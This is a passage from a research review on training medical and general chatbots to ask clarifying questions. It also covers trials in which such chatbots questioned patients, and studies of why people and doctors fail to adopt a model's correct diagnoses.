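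The training program rescales these amounts before using them, so the totals only show which behaviour it encourages. A lucky guess gets less than half the reward of a correct answer after a good question, so training encourages asking even when guessing usually works. But the model also gets the bonus for a useless question, as long as the request is ambiguous.

Li, Wu and Meng trained Qwen2.5-7B and tested each part of the reward on 1,952 questions about financial reports.

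| Reward used in training | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Without the value of the reply | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Without the bonus and penalty | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Final answer only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

Rewarding only the final answer barely taught the model to ask questions. The bonus and penalty accounted for most of the increase in asking, while rewarding the value of the reply made the questions more useful. Without the bonus and penalty, more questions failed, often because the model answered its own question without waiting for the user.

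The copy of the model that scores the replies has to stay frozen. When the model being trained scored them instead, the answer score fell to 0.607 and the model asked about only 23.3% of ambiguous questions.

Even with the full reward, about six in ten of the model's requests for clarification would be unnecessary. About 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, so out of 1,000, the model would ask for clarification on about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones. On two sets of general-knowledge questions it had not trained on, it asked only 5.6% and 9.4% of the time. The method also needs someone to label each training question as ambiguous or clear, which is easier for a table with two years than for a patient's description of a headache.

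### Users who stop answering

The simulated users described so far answer as many questions as the model is allowed to ask. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) also trained a model with simulated users who might lose patience. The model had to find out what image the user wanted. The researchers split detailed descriptions of photographs into separate details, hid 1 to 15 from each description, and had a language model turn the rest into an ordinary request.

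Qwen3-8B could ask one question for each hidden detail before writing a description of the image. Another model checked the description for the hidden details, and the reward was the share it included. The researchers ran 32 conversations for each request and subtracted their average reward from each conversation's reward. A detail that was easy to guess from the request would appear in most of the 32 descriptions, so including it earned almost nothing extra. The adjusted reward applied to everything Qwen3-8B had written in that conversation, including its private reasoning.

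A patient simulated user answered every question. An impatient one stopped answering after a random number of questions, which the model didn't know and which averaged about two thirds of the number it was allowed to ask. The researchers expected training with impatient users to teach a model to ask the most valuable questions first.

With a patient user, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the hidden details. The model trained with patient users recovered 78.2%, and the one trained with impatient users 76.4%. When the models could not ask questions, all three recovered between 13% and 19%, so the gain came from asking rather than from better guessing. Even when the test user was impatient, the model trained with impatient users recovered slightly less than the one trained with patient users (65.9% compared with 69.1%).

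The trained models also stopped too early when they could decide how many questions to ask. With a patient user, the patient-trained model asked roughly two fewer questions than when it had to ask one per hidden detail, and the impatient-trained model asked roughly five fewer. Across the tests, letting the models choose reduced the share of details recovered by an average of 7 to 13 percentage points. This is probably because the models never practised deciding when to stop. During training, either the number of questions was fixed in advance or the user ended the conversation.

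Pranav M R and colleagues then tested the patient-trained model with 76 people in a preregistered study. Each participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a similar image, and answered as many of the model's questions as they liked, up to 15. They did this six times, three with the trained model and three with the untrained one.

| Average per image | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
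| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Time taken | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

A computer scores similarity on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. On that scale, the trained model nearly doubled a small improvement. People answered fewer questions and finished sooner, but they read and wrote more words. The questions were about 21 words longer on average. Training had limited the number of questions but not their length, so the model may have learned to fit more into each one.

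The impatient simulated user stopped at random, however good the questions were, while real people stopped sooner with the better questioner. The researchers suggest that people stop once they feel they have said enough, and that future simulated users should do the same.

### Questions for patients

In *Aligning LLMs to Ask Good Questions*, Li, Mun and colleagues (2025) describe ALFA, a method that trains models separately on six attributes of a good medical question. The question should be clear, focused, medically accurate, relevant to the diagnosis, answerable by the patient, and neutral enough not to suggest an answer. For example, a question about a family history of breast cancer is more focused than one about whether anyone in the family has been ill.

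The training data came from r/AskDocs, the Reddit health forum, where the researchers collected more than 24,000 follow-up questions that people had asked about a poster's problem. The training had four steps:

1. A large Llama model rewrote a sample of these questions to make them better or worse on one attribute at a time, such as clearer or vaguer.
2. A language model compared the versions, and the researchers discarded the 13.9% of pairs in which the intended improvement was not apparent.
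3. They trained a separate model for each attribute to prefer the better version.
4. They combined the six models by averaging their weights.

In a test of 302 cases, each model questioned a simulated patient, and a separate program then chose a diagnosis or other answer from a list. Accuracy rose from 72.5% with the original eight-billion-parameter Llama model to 88.1% with the ALFA-trained version. A model trained only to imitate the human questions reached 85.1%. The three-point difference between ALFA and imitation amounts to nine cases, which could be chance. The difference was larger for a smaller Llama model, which reached 79.0% with imitation and 87.8% with ALFA.

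Leaving out the attribute about leading questions lowered the smaller model's accuracy the most, to 81.8%. When the researchers left out all three medical attributes, one question was clear and focused but suggested a diagnosis to the patient ("mono", or glandular fever). When they left out the three general attributes, the questions used medical terms that a patient might not know.

Questions that looked better did not always lead to better diagnoses. In one version of the training, a language-model judge preferred the trained model's questions to the original model's 98% of the time, and medical experts did so 86% of the time. But diagnostic accuracy was 84.4%, lower than for the averaged model, whose questions the judge preferred only 65% of the time.

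The simulated patient may be the cause. It had only the information that the real patient had posted on Reddit, mostly in reply to other people's questions. If a model asked something useful that nobody on Reddit had asked, the simulated patient could not answer. The test therefore can't distinguish questions that only sound good from questions that are better than the ones those people asked. Li, Mun and colleagues did not test the models with real patients. ALFA also trains a model only in what to ask, and other parts of the test system decided when to stop asking.

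### How the methods differ

The table lists what each method rewards and whether the score applies to each question or to the whole conversation.

| Method | What it rewards | Scored by | Simulated user in training | Tested on real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR-GATE | Making an ideal reply more likely | Conversation | Yes | No |
| Zhang, Knox and Choi | Share of users who get the answer they meant | Question or direct answer | Yes | No |
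| CollabLLM | Task success, engagement and brevity in simulated continuations | Each reply | Yes | 201 people writing documents |
| DialogGRPO | New facts, plus coverage of the final answer | Each question | Only to prepare the data | No |
| CIGAsk | Correct answer, decision to ask, and effect of the user's reply | Question and conversation | Yes | No |
| Pranav M R and colleagues | Share of hidden details recovered | Conversation | Yes, patient or impatient | 76 people describing images |
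| ALFA | The better of two versions of a question | Each question | No, only in testing | No |

The results do not show that scoring each question separately works better than giving one score per conversation, though the idea seems sensible. The researchers used different tasks, models and measures. Two of the methods have evidence of a benefit to real people, and one of those, by Pranav M R and colleagues, gives one score per conversation.

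### Simulated users who always cooperate

The simulated users in these methods have an advantage over most laypeople because their instructions state what they want or what the right answer is. Zhang and colleagues' simulated user works from a list of hidden facts and does not misremember, exaggerate or volunteer anything.

Rules like these affect what a model can learn. A simulated user that matches questions by meaning would probably answer "Was it a thunderclap onset?" as well as "Did the pain reach its worst within a minute?" Training then wouldn't favour the plainer question, although many patients could answer only that one. ALFA rewards plain wording, but its test can't show whether real patients find the questions easier.

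Open questions are also less useful in this kind of training than with people. A waiter who asks "Any requirements for your meal?" might hear about the price, the occasion and the need for a private room. The simulated user reveals only a detail that exactly matches the question, so a model gets more reward by asking about each item on the list. A doctor's final "Is there anything else?" would usually get no reward, even though it lets a patient mention something the doctor had not considered.

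A model may also learn to give up too soon or to accept replies too readily. The simulated user says it is not sure when a question matches nothing on the list, so rephrasing the question would rarely help. A real patient who says the same thing may not have understood, in which case rephrasing might help. The hidden facts are also always true, so the model never has to question a reply. If it asked the patient with stage four cancer whether her disease was treatable, she might repeat her mistaken belief that it was not, and this training would not teach the model to ask who had told her so.

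Models show signs of adapting to the simulated user they train with. The 72% preference for STaR-GATE's replies fell to 65% and 62% when other language models played the person, though these models may also have been worse at the role. CIGAsk was less affected, and its main result held when a smaller model played the user. But all the simulated users were cooperative language models, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their own gains are probably an upper limit because real people give partial answers, change the subject or refuse to elaborate.

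The two studies with real people used tasks in which a wrong reply was unlikely. People writing a blog post decided what they wanted it to say, and people describing a photograph could check it before answering each question. By contrast, someone with a headache has to remember how quickly the pain peaked, perhaps hours later and while still in pain.

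## Trials in which the model questions real people

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google research chatbot of the same name that questioned people about their real symptoms. The researchers offered it to Fitbit users in the United States from June 2025 to April 2026. About 40,000 people enrolled, and 13,917 completed at least one conversation. Each person got one of five versions at random. All five ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash and differed only in their instructions.

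### Five ways of taking a history

Breda and colleagues intended the user-led version to resemble an ordinary chatbot. It was instructed to respond as it normally would, keep to health topics, and list conditions that might match the symptoms. Two structured versions covered the standard topics of a medical history, such as when the symptoms began, how bad they were and what made them better or worse. One used set questions, and the other could choose its own wording. Two free versions chose what to ask, and one of them gave a provisional list of diagnoses after every reply. These four versions could ask no more than two questions per message and had to finish with five possible diagnoses.

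After the conversation or two weeks later, 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis they had received from a health professional. Three family doctors reviewed 517 of these conversations. They counted the model's list as accurate if the reported diagnosis was among its first five entries.

| Version | Reported diagnosis in the model's list | p-value against user-led chat |
|---|---|---|
| User-led | about 47% (inferred) | |
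| Structured, set questions | 77.51% for both structured versions together | 0.003 |
| Structured, flexible wording | | under 0.001 |
| Free, provisional list after each reply | 72.07% for both free versions together | 0.003 |
| Free, list only at the end | | 0.022 |

Breda and colleagues report that the four interviews were on average 27.57% more accurate than the user-led chat, but they don't say whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. They give each version's accuracy only in a chart. The four interviews averaged about 75%, so the user-led chat scored about 47% if the difference is in percentage points, or about 59% if it is relative.

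The advantage is probably 27.57 points, because the p-values fit a user-led score of 47% better than one of 59%. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two versions were equally accurate. With a user-led score of 59% and roughly 100 of the 517 people in each group, the free interviews would have needed to average about 76% to produce p-values of 0.003 and 0.022, but they averaged 72.07%. A score of 47% fits if the user-led group contained only about 40 people, which is plausible because the researchers favoured conversations that ended with a list of diagnoses, and some user-led conversations did not.

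The difference of about five points between the structured and free interviews could easily be due to chance (p = 0.235), so a fixed set of questions may work as well as letting the model decide what to ask. Breda and colleagues also gave the model survey answers from 1,509 other people, who had described a recent illness and then answered preset questions. The model's list of diagnoses included the reported one in 77.73% of these cases. The survey covered a different mix of illnesses, so this result does not prove that a form works as well as a conversation, but it suggests that much of the benefit comes from covering the standard topics.

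The gain also required no additional training. On the *MediQ* test, simply telling models to ask questions had made their answers worse. SymptomAI's instructions were much more detailed, including how many questions to ask at once and what not to ask again.

The model's questions may not explain the whole advantage, however. The model had to give five diagnoses in the interviews, while its instructions for the user-led chat set no number, and a shorter list is less likely to include the right one. The researchers also excluded conversations that a language model judged had too little information for any medical assessment. Those are the conversations where the most input is lost, so excluding them probably raised the scores, perhaps most of all for the user-led chat.

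Only 9% of participants reported a diagnosis, and they may differ from the rest. Some already had the diagnosis when they started the conversation, and a consultation gives people a better idea of which symptoms matter. Some reports may also be wrong because participants misremembered or misunderstood what a doctor told them.

### What the model did with the answers

A model that asks questions may not get useful answers. In one conversation that the doctors rated poor, someone wrote only "Fatigue". The model asked how long it had lasted, how severe it was and whether there were other symptoms, and the person replied "Headache". After more questions, the person added that the fatigue had lasted about a year. The reported diagnosis was Hashimoto's disease, which affects the thyroid, but the model could offer only a general list of causes of fatigue that included thyroid disorders.

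In a conversation that the doctors rated highly, someone described an urgent need to urinate, abdominal pain and cloudy urine. Over several messages, the model asked about timing, severity, fever and previous episodes, and the person answered nearly everything. The model ranked a urinary tract infection first, which matched the reported diagnosis. But the opening message had already pointed strongly to that diagnosis, so the questions may have added little.

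The model made good use of the information it obtained. For each of the 517 conversations, two doctors read the transcript with the model's diagnoses removed and wrote their own lists. A third doctor then compared all three lists without knowing who had written them. *SymptomAI*, a summary on Google's research blog (Breda and Sunshine, 2026), reports that this doctor ranked the model's list first in 53.3% of cases, compared with the 33% expected by chance. When either the model or a doctor, but not both, had listed the reported diagnosis, it was the model about 72% of the time. But the doctors could not ask their own questions, so these results compare how well they and the model interpreted a history, not how well they would have taken one.

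Newer Gemini models did only slightly better when they read the same conversations. The remaining errors may therefore come more from information missing from the conversations, or from illnesses that nobody can diagnose from a description, than from gaps in the model's medical knowledge. A newer model might also have asked better questions, but having it read old conversations doesn't test that.

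All these scores describe the model's list of diagnoses. Breda and colleagues did not test which diagnosis participants believed after reading the list, or whether they chose the right kind of care, so the trial measures input loss but not uptake loss. As graded by a language model, the list contained the reported diagnosis for 72.64% of the 1,228 people but ranked it first for only 43.16%. So in about three out of ten conversations, the right diagnosis appeared below at least one wrong one, and the participant would have had to pick it out.

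Breda and colleagues attribute most of the fall in accuracy in the Oxford trial to incomplete or misrepresented information from laypeople. But Bean and colleagues recorded a larger loss after a relevant condition had appeared in the conversation, and at most about half of the people who saw one included it in their answer. At that rate, a 27.57-point gain in the accuracy of the model's lists would raise people's own accuracy by no more than 14 points.

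### Questions before a clinic visit

Google has also tested AMIE, a chatbot designed for medical conversations, in a working clinic. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), AMIE took histories from 100 patients of a primary care practice in Boston, up to five days before an urgent appointment. A doctor watched each chat live and could stop it if the patient seemed at risk, but never needed to. The clinic's own doctor received the transcript and a summary before seeing the patient.

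AMIE keeps a running record of what the patient has reported, which diagnoses are possible and what information is still missing, and uses it to choose its questions. Before giving an assessment, it summarises the patient's account and invites the patient to correct the summary. The patient can then catch a misunderstanding that further questions might miss, such as a model taking "numb" literally when the patient meant that an arm was weak.

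Eight weeks after the appointment, the researchers looked up each patient's final diagnosis in the clinic's records. AMIE's list had included it in 90% of cases, and it was among the first three entries in 75%. Reviewers who did not know whether AMIE or a doctor had written each list and treatment plan rated AMIE's about as good overall as the doctors', although the doctors' plans were more practical and better value for money.

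These results are hard to compare with SymptomAI's. The study had no comparison group using a chatbot that did not ask questions, so it cannot show how much the questioning contributed. The clinic's doctors had also seen AMIE's list before making their own diagnoses, which may have influenced the records. Patients had to speak English and use a computer rather than a phone, and the study excluded pregnant women and people with mental health complaints.

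The study also did not score any decision by a patient. Everyone already had an appointment, and clinic staff had ruled out emergencies, so the choice between staying at home, seeing a doctor and going to hospital had been made before the chat with AMIE began. After each chat, the supervising doctor also corrected any mistakes AMIE had made. This was a sensible precaution, but it means the study cannot show what patients would have believed without the corrections.

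### Whether people answer

One of SymptomAI's free versions was a variant of Wayfinding AI, an earlier Google prototype that asks for more details about a health question. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* by Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), 130 people in the United States each used Wayfinding AI and an ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order, to explore a health question of their own.

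About 88% of Wayfinding AI's first replies included a clarifying question, compared with 8% of the ordinary version's. Conversations averaged 4.51 turns with Wayfinding AI and 3.69 with the ordinary version. The difference was larger for questions about the cause of a symptom (4.96 turns against 3.29). For other health questions, such as how a diet works, conversations with Wayfinding AI were if anything shorter.

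People did not seem to mind the questions. They rated Wayfinding AI more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to their situation. They also rated it more efficient, even though the conversations were longer. When they compared the two directly, however, they had no clear preference on efficiency or ease of use, or about which they would choose next time.

The two chatbots also had different layouts, which may explain some of the ratings. Wayfinding AI showed its questions in the main column and its best answer so far in another. The researchers did not check whether either chatbot's answers were correct, and people who don't know the right answer can't be expected to notice when a reply that feels well tailored is wrong.

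Sayres and colleagues chose this layout after three rounds of interviews with 33 people. In the first round, one prototype asked questions for at least four turns before answering, and another answered immediately and then asked questions. Eight of ten people preferred the one that asked first. In the second round, a prototype gave longer answers and placed questions inconsistently within them, and only one person in ten answered a question directly. Some had not noticed the questions, and one thought they were rhetorical.

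The simulated users in most training methods read every word of a reply and answer every question in it. A model trained with them would not learn that real people are likely to leave a question in the fourth paragraph unanswered. Putting a question where people will notice it may matter as much in practice as choosing the right one.

### Symptom checkers with set questions

In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared ChatGPT with Ada Health, an app that assesses symptoms through a questionnaire. They gave 600 people in Germany a short case that a real patient had written while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor and self-care. They then saw advice from either Ada or ChatGPT and chose again.

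| Correct choice for the case | Before Ada | After Ada | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 63.6% | 81.8% | 68.2% | 90.9% |
| See a doctor | 82.8% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| Self-care | 13.1% | 36.9% | 16.3% | 8.1% |
| All cases | 53.2% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 54.2% |

Ada's advice raised its users' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, while ChatGPT's advice did not raise accuracy. The percentages imply that Ada's group made 34 more correct choices after the advice than before, 29 of them in cases where self-care was enough. ChatGPT's group made eight more correct choices in the emergency and doctor cases but ten fewer in the self-care cases. Their choices therefore became more cautious, although their overall accuracy barely changed. The accuracy score treats a needless visit to the doctor and a missed emergency as equally bad, although a missed emergency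 can do far more harm. Only about 22 people in each group had an emergency case, so the improvements in those cases could be due to chance.

The research team entered the cases and showed participants only the results, so Ada's better performance did not come from questioning participants. Staff gave ChatGPT the full case in one message and asked how urgent it was and what to do. For Ada, three people independently answered its questions from the same text, and the researchers used the result that most of them got. The questions might have helped Ada interpret the case, but they could not reveal symptoms missing from the text.

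Ada's advantage more likely came from its advice and how it presented that advice. Ada would recommend self-care for minor cases, while ChatGPT's answers apparently pushed people towards seeing a doctor. In separate interviews, 24 people used one of the two systems themselves and explained their thinking aloud. They liked Ada's estimates of how many people with their symptoms had each condition. One complained that ChatGPT's reply was too generic, like the advice in any health guide. Several said that a long list of different or serious possibilities had confused them, and that they would see a doctor to be safe.

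Kopka and colleagues chose Ada for its strong performance in earlier tests, so the result doesn't mean that questionnaires are generally better than language models. In *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025) reviewed 19 studies and found that symptom checkers chose the right level of care in anywhere from 11.5% to 90.0% of cases, compared with 57.8% to 76.0% for language models and 47.3% to 62.4% for laypeople without help.

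### The same questions in a chat

A better comparison would keep the medical reasoning the same and change only how people supply their symptoms. Infermedica, which makes symptom checkers, has data of this kind from its public website. Visitors could choose a questionnaire with fixed answer options or a chat in which they wrote freely and a language model translated their words into standard medical terms. In both cases, the same software calculated the likely conditions and chose the next question. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* (Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues, 2026) analysed 116,890 completed assessments. The researchers have ties to Infermedica, which has a commercial interest in the results.

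| | Questionnaire | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Completed assessments | 100,533 | 16,357 |
| Share of people who finished after starting | 73% | 54% |
| Median time | 4 min 25 s | 8 min 21 s |
| Median number of symptoms and risk factors recorded | 32 | 36 |
| Share who answered a follow-up question about their plans | 5.9% | 31.2% |
| Of those, share who intended to follow the advice | 29.2% | 34.3% |

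The chat recorded four more findings per person but took almost twice as long, and nearly half of the people who started it gave up. Some of the extra findings may be wrong, since only 73% of the medical terms that the language model extracted were correct in an internal check of 2,500 messages. The people who finished the chat may also have had more to report in the first place.

The clearest difference was in reports of a recent stressful situation, which the chat recorded for 13.3% of users and the questionnaire for 1%. Marecka and colleagues attribute this to one open question near the start of the chat, which invited people to mention recent changes or anything else relevant. Questionnaire users could report stress only by listing it as a complaint. An open question can therefore bring out facts that specific questions miss.

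Chat users were more likely to say that they would follow the advice, but so few questionnaire users answered the question that the comparison is weak. Among those who answered after the software told them to call an ambulance, 11.5% of chat users and 4.9% of questionnaire users said that they would. The rest may have had good reasons, since no clinician checked whether the advice was right. If it was right, most people in such cases would not act on a correct conclusion, even from a tool that asked excellent questions.

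### What remains untested

Each of these studies tested part of the process that runs from a person's description to that person's decision.

| Study | Participants described their own health problem | Compared asking with not asking | Checked the model's answer | Checked the person's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breda and colleagues (SymptomAI) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Brodeur and colleagues (AMIE) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
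| Sayres and colleagues (Wayfinding AI) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kopka and colleagues (Ada and ChatGPT) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Marecka and colleagues (Infermedica) | Yes | No, both versions ask | No | Intentions only |
| Bean and colleagues (Oxford trial) | No | No | Yes | Yes |

There is good evidence that people will answer a chatbot's questions if they notice them, and that a structured interview makes the right diagnosis more likely to appear in the model's reply. But none of the studies compared a model that asks questions with one that doesn't and then checked whether people made better decisions. The study of image descriptions by Pranav M R and colleagues came closest. It found that a better questioner led to better results for real people, but the model wrote the final description itself, so people had no chance to overlook a right answer.

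A much larger trial will probably not fill this gap either. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, registered as NCT07250516, enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025, but its registry record gives no results. Participants read one of 48 cases, named up to three possible causes and chose a level of care. They then used either a search engine or the Chinese language model DeepSeek, and answered again. The researchers also tested models alone on the same cases, so the trial should measure both the interaction gap and the uplift, with web search for comparison.

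The trial does not vary how much the model asks. To exclude careless participants, it removes anyone who finished in under six minutes in the DeepSeek group, but in under three minutes in the search group. This difference could favour DeepSeek, because if people who rush tend to do worse, the DeepSeek group will lose more of its weakest participants.

A direct test could be done with about 480 people, half using a chatbot that asks questions and half using one that doesn't. In the Oxford trial, perfect questioning might have raised the share of people who named a relevant condition from about 33.5% to 46%, and a test with 480 people would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

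## Why users do not take up a correct answer

Good questions can help the model reach the right answer, but the user still has to adopt it. In the Oxford trial, at most about half of the people who saw a relevant condition included it in their final answer. Trials with doctors help isolate this step, because doctors know which facts matter and can give a model the whole written case. If they still score well below the model, missing symptoms are unlikely to be the main reason.

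### Trials with doctors and medical students

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial, in which access to GPT-4 barely improved doctors' scores. Fifty American doctors had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients, each with the history, examination and test results. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, such as Google, while the others had only the usual resources. The median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92% when a researcher entered the cases.

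Doctors' failure to take up the model's correct answers does not explain all of this 16-point gap. The doctors wrote their own prompts, while the researchers had refined theirs in advance, and Goh and colleagues suggest that this may explain the model's better score. The scoring also favoured thoroughness. Of the 19 points available for each case, 12 were for listing findings for and against three possible diagnoses, and only two were for the final diagnosis. A doctor in a hurry may not copy out all the findings that a model lists in seconds.

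The gap disappeared in a second trial, on decisions about tests and treatment. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 92 doctors five cases with no single right answer, such as what to do about a lung nodule found by chance. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0%, almost the same as GPT-4 alone, while doctors without it scored 35.7%. The scores are low because the marking scheme covered every answer that a panel of experts considered reasonable. Wrong answers lost no points, so the doctors with GPT-4 may have scored higher by writing more. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* cautions that the two trials' results may differ because of their tasks, information or scoring.

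Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the diagnosis cases again with 70 doctors and a version of GPT-4 instructed to work as a colleague. A facilitator showed the doctors how to paste in the whole case, so input loss was unlikely. One group saw the model's opinion before giving their own. The other group answered first, pasted in their answers along with the case, and then kept or revised them. The model also produced a table showing where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis.

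| Trial | Participants | Without the model | With the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 50 doctors | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, management | 92 doctors | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Everett and colleagues, model first | 27 doctors | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor first | 43 doctors | 75% | 82% | 87% |

The gap in diagnosis shrank from 16 points to between two and five. Everett and colleagues credit the design, since the model alone did no better than in the earlier trial. But no group used ordinary ChatGPT for comparison, and these doctors had more experience with AI, with about 39% using it at least weekly, compared with 16% in the earlier trial. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of the same trial, reports that the 75% comes from the first answers of the doctors who answered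 before the model. Part of their seven-point gain may therefore come from taking a second look at the case.

Medical students in Germany gained far more from a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) gave 68 students three cases of joint and immune diseases. Students with ChatGPT-4o put the right diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for students who had only websites and books. They also did better than ChatGPT-4o alone, which was right 71.6% of the time. The researchers made sure that students entered the complete case and a standard prompt, which asked for five diagnoses, each with a likelihood and a short explanation.

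The students' whole advantage over the model came from one case, a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis. ChatGPT-4o diagnosed her correctly only 17.6% of the time and usually suggested a form of arthritis that begins in childhood. The share of students with the right diagnosis fell from 73.5% before they consulted it to 52.9% afterwards. They still beat the model because many already knew the answer, even though its advice misled some of them. On the other two cases, the trial's figures imply that the model was right 67 times out of 68 and the students 61 times, a gap of about nine percentage points.

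Even so, when the model's first suggestion was right, the students adopted it in 65 of 73 cases (89%). They knew some medicine, and the right answer was easy to find because, when the model listed it at all, it was almost always at the top.

### Long lists and long replies

A reply that names several conditions without ranking them leaves the choice to the user, but an experiment with radiologists suggests that ranking them can backfire. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 radiologists diagnose 20 cases from a short description and scans. One group worked without a model, and the others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats.

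| Format of the advice | Average length | Model's first diagnosis right | Change in radiologists' accuracy | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 63 words | 75% | +5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 209 words | 65% | +2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 189 words | 80% | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

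The change in accuracy is relative to the group without a model, and only the 12.2-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The ranges in the last two columns depend on whether the model's explanation was also right. Radiologists who saw the list usually followed its first entry, even when that entry was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors stop considering anything else because a list of five looks complete.

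GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step, which gave the reasoning format an advantage. The format still did better after the researchers adjusted for this statistically, but it had no significant benefit in cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. The experiment doesn't show whether a ranked list is better than an unranked one, because no participant saw an unranked list.

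Users may also miss the right answer because it is buried in a long reply. The radiologists did best with replies three times as long as the shortest ones, so this was not a serious problem for them. Laypeople are more likely to be affected because they can't skim a medical text for the important line. Long lists confused several of the people Kopka and colleagues interviewed, but the researchers did not test whether shorter replies would have helped.

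### First guesses and visible errors

People may also hold on to what they thought before they asked. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first. This is consistent with doctors sticking to their first answers, but the model also often repeated those answers, despite instructions to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's opinion. In a sample of cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses reappeared in the model's list 48% of the time when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it had not, so some doctors who answered first did not get an independent second opinion.

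However, they were willing to change their minds. They got full marks for the final diagnosis and next steps in 61 of 146 cases before seeing the model's opinion, and in 88 afterwards. Their marks fell in 8% of cases. The rheumatology students had also written down a diagnosis before consulting the model, and they still adopted most of its correct suggestions.

First guesses probably do more harm among laypeople. People interviewed by Kopka and colleagues accepted advice because it fitted what they already knew or had experienced, which is a poor test if they know little about the condition. A layperson who mentions a guess in the first message may also get a reply that supports it. Users would avoid this, and lose nothing, if they mentioned the guess only after the model had given its own answer.

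A visible mistake can make people distrust later advice that is right. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) cites experiments in which an algorithm's early errors led people to rely on it too little afterwards. This can happen only if people notice the error. A layperson may miss a wrong drug dose that a doctor might spot, and notice only obvious errors, such as an Australian emergency number given to someone in Britain. Distrust is unlikely to explain much of the Oxford result, because participants completed at most two scenarios.

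### Telling good suggestions from bad

The best-supported explanation for laypeople is that they can't tell which suggestions are right. In the Oxford trial, the conditions people listed were correct only slightly more often than those the chatbots had suggested. Doctors are much better at this. The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed more than 90% of the right advice but only about 30% of the wrong advice. *Medical clinical minds meet artificial intelligence* surveyed Italian doctors, who rated their agreement with three diagnoses that ChatGPT had suggested for one case. The correct diagnosis, which was listed first, averaged 4.07, the second 1.82 and the third 2.57, so the doctors weren't simply following the order of the list.

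More training seems to help even among doctors. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of decisions about breast scans, found that more senior trainees were much less likely to be swayed by a model's wrong estimates (odds ratio 0.09). Only 20 trainees took part, so the true effect could be considerably smaller.

Using a model can also weaken people's sense of when they are right. Before the rheumatology students consulted ChatGPT-4o, the more confident they were in a diagnosis, the more likely it was to be correct. Afterwards they were more confident on average, but their confidence no longer indicated whether they were right.

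If people can't judge a suggestion themselves, the model could give its level of certainty. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 192 people, who each answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of prepared answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each reasoning step, a third saw the model's least certain words highlighted, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information.

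None of the displays reliably made people more accurate. Highlighting words made people agree with the model more often, and scores for each step made them less likely to check other sources. Such displays can help only if the model is less confident when it is wrong, but the researchers deliberately kept confident wrong answers because current models behave this way. Villavicencio and colleagues also cite earlier research in which the words "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, while an impersonal statement of uncertainty worked less well.

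Showing the model's reasoning has given mixed results even with doctors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors who saw a biased answer often did no better than before, or did worse, and seeing the reasoning behind it did not help. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, describe another experiment in which explanations containing errors made doctors agree with diagnoses more often. Reasoning helps readers who can spot the faulty step, which laypeople usually can't, so the radiologists' 12-point gain is a poor guide to how reasoning would affect the public.

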